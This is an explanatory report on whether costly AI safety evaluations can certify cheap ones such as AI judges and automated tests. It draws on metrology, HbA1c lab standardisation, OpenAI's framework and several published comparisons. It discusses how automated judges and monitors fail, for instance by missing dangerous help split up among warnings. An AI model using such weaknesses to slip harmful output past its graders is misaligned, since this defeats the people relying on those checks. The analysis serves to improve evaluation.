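# Can One Expensive AI Safety Evaluation Certify Cheaper Ones?

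## What does it mean for one AI evaluation to certify another?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to do something its developer has forbidden. The tester gives the system a set of prompts or tasks and records its output, which a grader then scores. The grader can be a person, a set of software tests, or another AI model, called an AI judge. Some evaluations take minutes and cost little beyond computing time, while others take months. In a wet-lab uplift study, for example, novices attempt real laboratory work with and without an AI system's help, and researchers compare how far each group gets.

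Developers trust the slow evaluations more but release models too quickly to run them each time. OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model. In 2026, it published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* on 23 April, the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which covers three models, on 9 July, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September. By 22 September it had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom listing shows an update to Sol and Luna on 7 October and another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. A laboratory study lasting a few months would often report on a model that the developer had already replaced.

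Developers run cheap tests on everything and an expensive evaluation occasionally. They hope to use the expensive one (the reference evaluation) to certify the cheap procedure, so that if the two agreed when somebody compared them, people can act on the cheap result alone. Whether they can depends on how they want to use the result and on what has changed since the comparison.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

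OpenAI has made this arrangement company policy in its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

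OpenAI defines scalable evaluations as automated tests that use proxies to approximate whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Each has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. The expensive evaluations, called deep dives, consist of red-teaming (experts probing the model by hand for dangerous behaviour), expert consultations, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. OpenAI says it separates the two because of its pace of release, since advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less new training.

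The purpose of the deep dives is not entirely clear, because OpenAI describes it in two ways. In the framework, OpenAI defines them as "validating the scalable evaluations' findings" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes a deep dive a second opinion on one model. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says they are meant to ensure that the scalable evaluations are "measuring the right things", which makes a deep dive a check on the test. The design depends on the purpose, since a second opinion requires studying the model in question, while checking a test requires studying several models, including some that scored low. You can't learn how often a test misses a capability by looking only at the models it flagged.

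The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether to order a deep dive. Every covered model undergoes the scalable evaluations, and the group reviews a report of the results. The group may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If the scores fall below the indicative thresholds, the group may also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

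A model that scores low may therefore get no deep dive. The group can still order one, and the framework's introduction calls deep dives "periodic", but OpenAI's rules for threshold decisions set no interval. If a cheap test wrongly gives some models low scores, those models are the least likely to get the deep dive that would reveal the error.

OpenAI used both routes for GPT-6 Astra. In cybersecurity, the model's scores were high, and expert work followed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on internal tests and expert assessments. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that it had seen the answers in training, so they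 built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

In biology, OpenAI tested for the Critical level with four prediction tasks. Astra fell short on all four, so the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI also wrote that indicative thresholds were difficult to set for three of the tasks, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them.

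For the lower, High level in biology OpenAI used four question sets:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

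Astra cleared three of the four thresholds. OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution and says further wet-lab studies may change that conclusion. The thresholds are based on human experts' scores on the same questions. The 31% threshold, for instance, is roughly the score of the 80th-percentile virologist in a group of 36. That is a sensible threshold, but none of the four comes from comparing people's question scores with what they then managed to do in a laboratory.

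Version 2 of the framework appears to still be in force in early December 2026, though a revision is coming. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Astra card, two weeks after OpenAI's promise, still applied the existing thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for structured safety arguments about training runs. The posts in its safety listing from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

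OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, keeps the same arrangement and adds a rule for reading the results. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. In both documents, OpenAI also treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This complicates the rule, because a low score can rule out a capability only if you know roughly how far it might fall below the model's true ability. OpenAI narrows this gap by counting refusals as successes and by testing versions of the model that don't refuse. Somebody would still have to measure the remaining gap, and the obvious way is to compare the results with those of a reference evaluation.

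### Calibration, validation, certification and accreditation

People in this area use "calibrate", "validate", "certify" and "accredit" almost interchangeably, but the words mean different things when applied to a police breathalyser. A technician calibrates the device by passing gas with a known alcohol content through it and recording the error in the reading. Researchers validate it by showing that breath readings track blood alcohol well enough for roadside use. A certification body attests that the device meets a written standard, and an accreditation body attests that the testing laboratory is competent. A well-calibrated breathalyser still can't detect cannabis, and an accredited laboratory can test a bad device.

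Calibration means comparing an AI judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same answers. Validation means showing that what they both score is related to the harm. One could measure a model's virology score perfectly and still not know whether the model would help a novice in the lab. OpenAI's deep dives do some of each. A certificate builds on both. It is a statement that people may rely on a cheap procedure for a named use, with a stated error, scope and expiry date.

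The certificate applies to the evaluation procedure, not to the AI system. A test can be certified even if a developer's latest model fails it. The procedure includes the prompts, settings, grader, scoring rule and any threshold, and changing any of these makes it a different procedure. On the tacit-knowledge test in the table, the same answers from Astra score 63% or 90% depending on how one counts refusals, which is enough to move the result across the 80% line. OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so scores in older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

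### A panel, a judge and a short test

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chat model gives dangerous help to people who ask about toxic chemicals. (The numbers here are invented.) Three toxicologists read each conversation in full, debate it, and vote on whether it is a violation or acceptable. Each conversation takes them most of an hour, so they stop after 500.

An AI judge, a language model with a written rubric, can then give the same kind of verdict in seconds. The developer runs it on the panel's 500 conversations, which become the calibration set. The judge flags 90 of the 100 conversations the panel called violations and passes 380 of the 400 the panel called acceptable. If we treat the panel's verdicts as correct, the judge's sensitivity (the share of violations it flags) is 90%, and its specificity (the share of acceptable outputs it doesn't flag) is 95%.

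The last evaluation is a short automated test in which a script searches the answers to 200 fixed prompts for telltale phrases. Engineers run it on every new build. Having the toxicologists review those answers would take too long, so the developer checks the script against the judge. This creates a delegation chain, a sequence of evaluations in which people check each level only against the level above it. Metrology, the science of measurement, sets strict conditions for when a chain like this ties a result to its reference, a property called traceability.

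### What a certificate can license

The judge agreed with the panel on 470 of 500 conversations (94%). How strong this evidence is depends on the claim the developer wants to make.

The least demanding claim is a ranking of systems. Say model A gives dangerous help in 2% of real conversations and model B in 4%. The judge will flag about 6.7% of A's conversations and 8.4% of B's. Both figures are much too high because most of the flags are false alarms, but the order is right as long as the judge has the same error rates on both models. If A hedges its answers in a way that confuses the judge, and the false-alarm rate on A rises from 5% to 8%, the judge will flag 9.6% of A's conversations and the safer model will look worse. A milder version of this happened with Astra, which refused some biology questions much more often than earlier models did. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, so some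 scores jumped, and the company attributed most of the jump to safety training rather than new capability.

Estimating an average rate requires more information. To recover the true 2% from the measured 6.7%, the developer has to know the judge's error rates and correct for them, and small mistakes in those rates can change the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate on A is really 4% but the developer assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is about 0.8%. OpenAI avoids this problem with its Production Benchmarks, which are sets of difficult conversations modelled on real use. It offers the scores for comparing models and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

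If the developer's rule is to release any model with a rate under 1%, the small mistake about false alarms lets through a model at twice the limit. An estimate can carry a margin of error, but a release decision must be yes or no, and wrongly releasing a model and wrongly blocking one rarely do equal harm. OpenAI's indicative thresholds have to support this kind of pass or fail claim. The decision is much easier when the true rate is far from the limit. If the true rate were 20%, a fairly poor judge would be good enough, and the decision would be easier than estimating the rate exactly.

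A verdict on a single output is the hardest to certify, because errors no longer average out. Of 10,000 conversations with model A, 200 contain violations. The judge catches 180 of them but also flags 490 acceptable conversations, so any given flag is right only about 27% of the time, even though the judge agreed with the panel 94% of the time. The monitors that OpenAI runs over its models during training have to give verdicts of this sort. For the most serious alerts, which report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

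### Past agreement and future reliance

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still object. The judge agreed with the panel on 500 conversations with the models that existed in, say, March. By September the developer has a new model whose output no toxicologist has read, and the March result doesn't show that the judge and the panel would agree on it.

Stated that generally, the objection is too broad, because it also applies to kitchen scales. People rely on a scale between checks because they know how the spring works and what wears it out, and because flour does not change from one week to the next. There is less reason to rely on an AI judge in this way. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model reaches its verdicts, and the developer keeps replacing the model it judges, often to change the behaviour being judged. Tests can also become less informative over time. OpenAI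 thinks two of its four High-level biology tests may be saturated, meaning that they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and is considering retiring them.

To serve as a certificate, a record of agreement must name the claim it supports, because the same 94% can support a ranking and be nearly worthless for a single flag. It must give the error in each direction with the measurement uncertainty, because 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 83% to 94%. It must also state the systems, behaviours, conditions and period for which the figures hold, and give some reason to expect them to hold there. Probably the best reason is that the judge has kept much the same error rates across several models that differed from one another in the ways the next one is likely to differ. A single comparison on a single model can't show this, however many conversations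 the panel reads. Finally, the certificate needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, such as a new version of the judge or a sharp rise in refusals. Changes that alter the cheap procedure's error after certification are called drift.

OpenAI already does some of this. It names the use, sets indicative thresholds in advance and aims for evaluations with high precision and high recall, meaning few false alarms and few misses. But its framework gives no figure for either and sets no deadline for repeating a deep dive.

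## What does calibration traceability require, and can AI evaluation supply it?

Metrologists expect a stated error and a schedule of repeat checks before they call a measurement result traceable. Their definition comes from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains for the main international measurement bodies. Under the JCGM's entry *metrological traceability*, a result is traceable if it "can be related to a reference through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations" and each of those calibrations contributes to the stated uncertainty. With the JCGM's notes, this comes to five conditions:

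- A specified reference. This can be the definition of a unit (as some laboratory realises it in practice), a measurement standard such as a weight of known mass, or a measurement procedure.
- An established hierarchy. People must settle which measurements they will check against which.
- An unbroken, documented chain. Every comparison needs a record that an auditor could follow.
- Uncertainty at every link. A comparison with no stated error doesn't count.
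- A date. The description of the reference must include when people used it to set up the chain.

*Metrological Traceability*, a guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that only results can be traceable, never instruments or laboratories. Owning a scale that NIST calibrated doesn't make your weighings traceable. You would also have to describe how you weighed things, state an uncertainty for the result, and show that the scale was still working properly at the time. By the same rule, only the scores from an AI judge or benchmark could be traceable, not the judge or benchmark itself.

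### From a kitchen scale to the kilogram

Suppose a technician puts a 1,000 g weight on a bakery's scale and the scale reads 1,003 g. The technician records an offset of 3 g, which the baker subtracts from then on. A calibration laboratory had certified the weight by comparing it with more accurate weights of its own. A national institute such as NIST had compared those weights with the national standard, which it ties to the definition of the kilogram.

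Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris, which its keepers used only once every 50 years. Calibrating a very small weight against it took a long chain of measurements, and Possolo and colleagues note that the uncertainty grew with the number of comparisons. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature. Laboratories can use this definition to measure mass themselves with a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, so the chain can be much shorter.

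*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), from New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory, uses a similar balance to show what passes down the chain. Suppose the technician's weight is really 999 g. The scale's true offset is then 4 g, so a 500 g bag of flour reads 504 g, and the baker subtracts only 3 g to get 501 g. Every corrected weighing is 1 g too heavy, and the technician could recheck the scale every week with the same weight without finding the error. An AI judge can inherit an error in the same way. If a panel of toxicologists wrongly passes some type of dangerous answer, a judge that copies the panel will pass it too, and their close agreement won't reveal the mistake.

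The inherited error does no harm if the baker only wants to know the difference in weight between two bags, because it is the same for both and cancels out. For the same reason, a ranking of AI models is easier to certify than a rate. But *Modelling Metrological Traceability* warns that this cancellation depends on a very simple model of the balance, in which the offset is the same for every load. An AI judge that makes more mistakes on one AI model than on another is like a balance whose offset changes with the load, so its errors don't cancel out.

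According to NIST's official policy, traceability alone does not guarantee that a measurement is fit for its purpose, because the definition sets no limit on how large the uncertainty may be. The bakery's weighings could be fully traceable with an uncertainty of 5 g, which is fine for flour but too large for saffron. The JCGM adds that traceability does not rule out mistakes either.

### HbA1c, a quantity that depends on a procedure

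Traceability is usually harder to establish than it is for mass, since nobody disputes what a kilogram of flour is. Clinical chemists often have to agree on a procedure before they can agree on a quantity. One example is HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. Glucose sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. But glucose can attach in several places, other molecules attach as well, and different tests detect different mixtures of the resulting molecules.

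Mosca, Goodall and colleagues (2007) counted at least 30 commercial tests for glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) in *Global standardization of glycated hemoglobin measurement*. They belonged to a working group that the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) had set up in 1995 to standardise these tests. The group developed a reference procedure, which the IFCC approved in July 2001. The NGSP, the US standardisation programme, describes the procedure in *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*. An enzyme first cuts the haemoglobin into fragments. The laboratory then measures how much of one fragment, from the end of the protein's beta chain, has glucose attached and how much does not. The reference laboratories calibrate the measurement with mixtures of purified glycated and unglycated haemoglobin.

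A busy hospital can't do this for every patient, so the IFCC uses the procedure to check manufacturers' methods. Under the scheme the IFCC (2018) describes, a manufacturer measures 24 blind samples, which are really 12 identical pairs. The gap between the manufacturer's results and the reference values shows the method's systematic error, and the gap between two identical samples shows its random error. (An AI judge could take the same test if somebody slipped each conversation into the set twice.)

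The NGSP also certifies methods, but only under good conditions. Rohlfing (2026), in *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data*, explains that the manufacturer runs the certification test at its own site, with one instrument and one batch of chemicals. Rohlfing therefore tells laboratories to look also at field results from a proficiency test, in which CAP sends the same blood samples to thousands of laboratories three times a year.

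Agreement between laboratories has improved. In the two 2010 surveys, the standard deviation across all laboratories was between 3.5% and 4.2% of the average result. In the second survey of 2026, which had about 2,530 laboratories, it was between 2.5% and 2.7%, and 96.8% to 98.8% of results were within 6% of the target, depending on the sample. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to certification, because the NGSP had already been certifying methods for 14 years by 2010, and manufacturers also brought out better instruments between the surveys.

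The remaining disagreement matters for some patients. One of the 2026 samples had a target of 6.34%, and the laboratories' results had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Roughly 95% of laboratories would therefore report between 6.0% and 6.65%. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5%, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on which laboratory tested the blood.

Some laboratories in England lost their link to the reference without noticing. The BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reported that Trinity Biotech machines had been giving results that were too high. Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), by a group of British laboratory specialists, describes what went wrong. Luton and Dunstable Hospital invited more than 11,000 patients for a new test, and about three quarters came. In 45% of the repeat tests, the first result had been off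 by more than the allowed margin. Many patients had been told they had diabetes when they had a milder condition.

The specialists found that some laboratories had compared their results with the average for other users of the same method, when they should have used values traceable to the IFCC's standards. If every machine of one type drifts upward, that average drifts too, and each laboratory's results still look accurate. The same could happen to a developer who checks an AI judge against other judges built on the same underlying model. The specialists also think laboratories would have caught the problem months earlier if they had monitored their own patients' average result, which very few did. A developer can cheaply monitor how often its judge flags ordinary traffic, although a jump might also mean that the model being judged has changed.

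### Commutability, or whether the calibration sample behaves like the real thing

Laboratories usually calibrate with manufactured reference materials, because fresh patient blood is scarce and doesn't keep. These materials can introduce errors even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose a patient's blood and a reference material both contain 50 units of some protein. An old method reads 50 for both, but a new method reads 50 for the blood and 60 for the material, because the material's preservative interferes with it. Technicians who calibrate the new method on the material will scale all of the method's readings down by a sixth, so the patient's blood will read about 42 instead of 50.

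A material that avoids this problem is called commutable. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, explain that the same amount of the substance has to produce the same response in the reference material as in routine samples, whichever measuring system one uses. They add that commutability is a property of a material for a particular pair of methods, so a material that is commutable for one pair may not be for another.

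This happened with tests for cytomegalovirus, a common virus that is dangerous to transplant patients. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* explains that it is hard to get enough virus from patients, so the World Health Organization's standard and the commercial materials contain virus grown in tissue culture. Some commercial materials were commutable between certain methods but not others. Laboratories don't routinely check commutability because a study across many sites is difficult to organise.

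Calibration can help a great deal when the material is commutable. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* examined tests for soluble transferrin receptor, a protein that doctors measure to detect iron deficiency. Different methods disagreed by 1.6 to 8.1 mg/L on individual patients' samples. After the manufacturers recalibrated to one commutable material, the disagreement fell to between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L. This is better evidence for calibration than the HbA1c surveys because the researchers compared results before and after a single change.

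For an AI judge, the calibration set is the material. The judge's verdicts must relate to those of the panel of toxicologists in the same way on the set's transcripts as on the outputs the judge will later score. Developers have much the same reason as virologists to use an artificial substitute. Real violations are rare, so it is easier to write 100 of them by hand or get them from an older model with its safeguards off. Many of these will be blatant, and the judge and the panel will agree on nearly all of them. If the next model gives dangerous help in fragments hidden among warnings, the judge may miss far more than the 10% of violations it missed in calibration.

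To find out, the developer has to have the panel and the judge score the same sample of the new model's real outputs, and check whether their verdicts relate to each other as they did in the calibration set. This takes toxicologists' time, which the judge was supposed to save. Because commutability depends on the pair of methods, a developer who replaces the judge has to check again, even if the transcripts haven't changed.

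A similar problem arises when people turn benchmark scores into estimates of real-world risk. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying the share of harmful prompts of a given type that a model answers by the share of real queries of that type. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the benchmark prompts about self-harm, and such queries made up 0.05% of a large collection of real chats. This gives about one harmful answer per 100,000 queries. For sexual content, the same formula gives about nine per 1,000 (the paper reports 1.2 per 1,000, which doesn't follow from its inputs). The conversion is useful because it puts categories on one scale, but it is correct only if the model refuses real queries as often as benchmark prompts.

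### What do you check the best measurement against?

Each evaluation in a chain gets its authority from the one above, so the top one seems to have none. The philosopher Hasok Chang studied this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, early scientists needed to know its temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred those. Chang argues more broadly that scientists can use a poor standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. For example, people first judged temperature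 by touch, then built thermometers that they now trust more than touch.

Eran Tal, another philosopher of measurement, asked a similar question about atomic clocks in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011). No clock measures seconds perfectly, and the best clocks can't be checked against a better one. Tal argues that metrologists can still justify claims of accuracy if the clocks agree to within the uncertainty that physicists estimated for each of them. This test is stricter than agreement alone because physicists must first work out what could make each clock go wrong and by how much.

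Metrologists do roughly this. National institutes compare their standards under an international agreement and publish the results. For HbA1c, *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* describes a network of 14 reference laboratories and 12 studies comparing them. In each study the laboratories measured unknown samples, known samples, newly made calibrators and stored calibrators, so the organisers could tell whether a discrepancy came from a careless laboratory or a deteriorated calibrator.

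The comparisons don't always go well. IFCC's *EurA1c 2021* (2022) reports that when five of the top laboratories assigned reference values to samples for a European survey, there was a wide spread between them and quite a high uncertainty. For one of the next year's samples, IFCC's *EurA1c 2022* (2023) reports a value of 41.7 ± 0.8 mmol/mol from five laboratories. Anyone lower in the chain could use these reports to judge how far to trust the top laboratories' values that year.

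A developer could copy this by hiring several panels of toxicologists to review the same conversations without conferring with each other. If the panels disagreed, as human reviewers of AI output often do, the developer would learn how uncertain its reference was. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because panels that all used the developer's rubric would probably all miss a route to a toxic chemical that the rubric left out. The panels should therefore differ in whatever could cause errors, such as their training, their instructions and who pays them.

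### Testing AI evaluation against the conditions

The table compares HbA1c with the invented chain from earlier, in which toxicologists check an AI judge and the judge checks a script.

| Condition | HbA1c | Toxicologists, judge and script |
|---|---|---|
| Specified reference | The IFCC procedure | A written procedure for the panel: who sits on it, what they read, how they vote |
| Hierarchy | Reference laboratories, then manufacturers, then hospitals | Panel, then judge, then script |
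| Documented chain | Certificates and records of blind tests | Saved conversations and verdicts, with exact versions of the judge, rubric and script |
| Uncertainty | Stated for reference values and for methods | Known for the judge on the 500 calibration conversations; unknown for the panel, and for the judge on new models |
| Date | Reference laboratories compare results twice a year | Easy to record, but new models may arrive within weeks |

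Traceability mostly requires bookkeeping, which is easier with software than in a hospital. A developer can save exact copies of every conversation and rerun the judge on them, whereas a blood sample eventually spoils. The only serious scientific problem is estimating the measurement uncertainty.

Current practice falls well short of this. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on simple proportions, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. The benchmarks typically had no confidence intervals. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 specialists, says that methods of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. This may just mean that the field is young, since HbA1c testing had similar problems before it was standardised.

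Perrier (2025) suggests in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that the problem may go deeper. Physical measurement rests on rules, such as the rule that the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up. Nobody has a comparable rule for combining capability, robustness and alignment, and it isn't always clear that systems can even be ranked on them. AI systems can also change internally in ways that outsiders can't see, so two different scores might mean that the test is unreliable or that the system has changed. Perrier wants to build a theory that would solve these problems, drawing partly on metrology and partly on psychometrics, the science of measuring traits such as intelligence. But if he is right about the present, calling an AI evaluation "traceable" overstates what the evaluator can deliver. Toxicologists may also agree on every chemical fact in an answer and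 still disagree about whether it counts as dangerous help.

The opposite view is that agreeing on a procedure is enough. The JCGM accepts a procedure as a reference, and Possolo and colleagues write that even categories can be traceable to a reference the relevant community accepts, though not to the international system of units. In their example, a technician counts 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells, give or take 8. The number is meaningful only if there is a standard for what a neutrophil is. For that standard, they suggest a varied set of pictures with a written description.

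A violation rate is also a count, and a rubric with plenty of worked examples could replace the pictures. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the vocabulary's concepts apply directly to medical AI systems. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) similarly says in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that its expertise in traceability can be applied to AI development. But it admits that its emphasis on rigour makes it hard to keep up with the field, and it doesn't expect to do the continuing checks on AI products itself.

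The second view is right about units, I think most metrologists would agree, but an agreed procedure settles only what people are measuring.

Traceability doesn't establish whether a result matters, as the history of HbA1c shows. The American scale is based on the method used in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large study that linked patients' HbA1c to later eye, kidney and nerve damage. The IFCC's procedure is purer and gives lower numbers. To convert an IFCC value to the American scale, the NGSP multiplies it by 0.09148 and adds 2.152, so 48 mmol/mol becomes 6.5%. Blood with no HbA1c on the IFCC scale would still read about 2.2% on the American one. American doctors kept the less pure scale largely because they knew what its numbers meant for their patients.

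No such trial has tested the toxicologists' verdicts. To run one, researchers would have to give some people answers that the panel calls violations and others answers that it calls acceptable, then compare how far each group gets in a laboratory. They couldn't ethically let anyone make a real chemical weapon, so they would have to use a harmless substitute. They would then have to argue, without a direct test, that success with the substitute predicts success with the weapon.

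## How well have cheap evaluations matched expensive ones when checked?

Researchers have seldom run a cheap AI evaluation and an expensive one side by side and published both results. One of the clearest comparisons comes from software, where the cheap evaluation is a set of automated tests and the expensive one is the judgment of the people who maintain the code.

### Automated tests and code maintainers

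SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI model changes the code, and a script runs tests to check whether the change solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer would then decide whether to merge the change into the official code. Maintainers also care about things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the code follows the project's style.

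In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on a review of such changes by four maintainers from three of the projects. They looked at 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the changes. On average, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

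This figure is corrected for the maintainers' strictness. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Without the correction, the average gap would have been 34.9 points.

Almost a third of the apparent error in the tests was probably noise in the reference. Some of that noise seems to have come from the maintainers' taste. They rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being ready on average, even though they turned down a third of them. They were also working on old versions of the code, without the automated checks they normally have.

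The correction assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI changes as with good human ones, and it depends on a small sample. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error leaves this uncertainty out. The gap is large either way, but a developer wouldn't know how much to subtract from future test scores. The correction also can't fix individual verdicts, since dividing by 0.68 raises the average without showing which rejected changes should have been accepted.

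The tests were much more reliable when they failed a change than when they passed one. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. But even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some had poor code quality, while others broke something else or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review.

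Tests in other benchmarks wrongly reject good work more often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working code. Others check too little and pass incomplete work. The best models had scored 80.3%, so they almost certainly passed some of the broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

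METR also found weak evidence that the gap is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5 points and the trend is based on only five models. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the difference went the other way.

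Test scores were a decent guide to large differences between models, but not to small ones. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, on 51. But maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus 4's changes, because many of the additional changes that passed the tests were badly written. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, about as many as Anthropic's best models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

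### Written biology tests and laboratory work

In biology, the reference evaluation takes months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of tasks that stood in for work somebody could misuse. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Neither group was taught the techniques.

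Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on partial progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62.

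Written tests had suggested a much larger effect than the trial found. Leading models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, and the researchers chose the models for the trial by their benchmark scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a similar experiment done entirely on computers. Novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert scores.

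The two experiments used different people and different tasks, so they aren't a calibration set, but their results differ enough to need an explanation. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

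The trial does not rule out that AI gave real help. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Asking experts, as OpenAI did for some of its biology thresholds, is also a cheap procedure, and here the predictions were badly wrong for both groups.

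The trial mainly gives developers reason to doubt that a written score can estimate how much a model would help in a laboratory. It doesn't show whether written scores rank models correctly, because participants could switch between models at any time. Under OpenAI's rule, some tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish one. The result is consistent with the second part of that rule, but the trial didn't test the first, because no participant used a model that had scored low. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models before the eight weeks were over.

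### An AI judge corrected with 250 labels

AI judges have done better in at least one comparison. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) took 4,961 questions that people had asked chatbots and collected answers from five configurations of AI models. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer for quality, and so did a reference grader that cost about 16 times as much.

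The researchers held back some of the reference scores and used the rest to learn how cheap scores convert into expensive ones. They then applied the conversion to the answers whose reference scores they had held back. The rankings were better when the conversion also accounted for an answer's length, because AI judges tend to overrate long answers.

With reference scores on 5% of the questions (about 250), the method put 99% of pairs of configurations in the right order and cut the total cost by a factor of 14. Its average across all the sample sizes tested was 94%. This is a good result, but five configurations make only ten pairs, and four of those pairs include a configuration set up to give confusing, low-quality answers, which should be easy to rank last.

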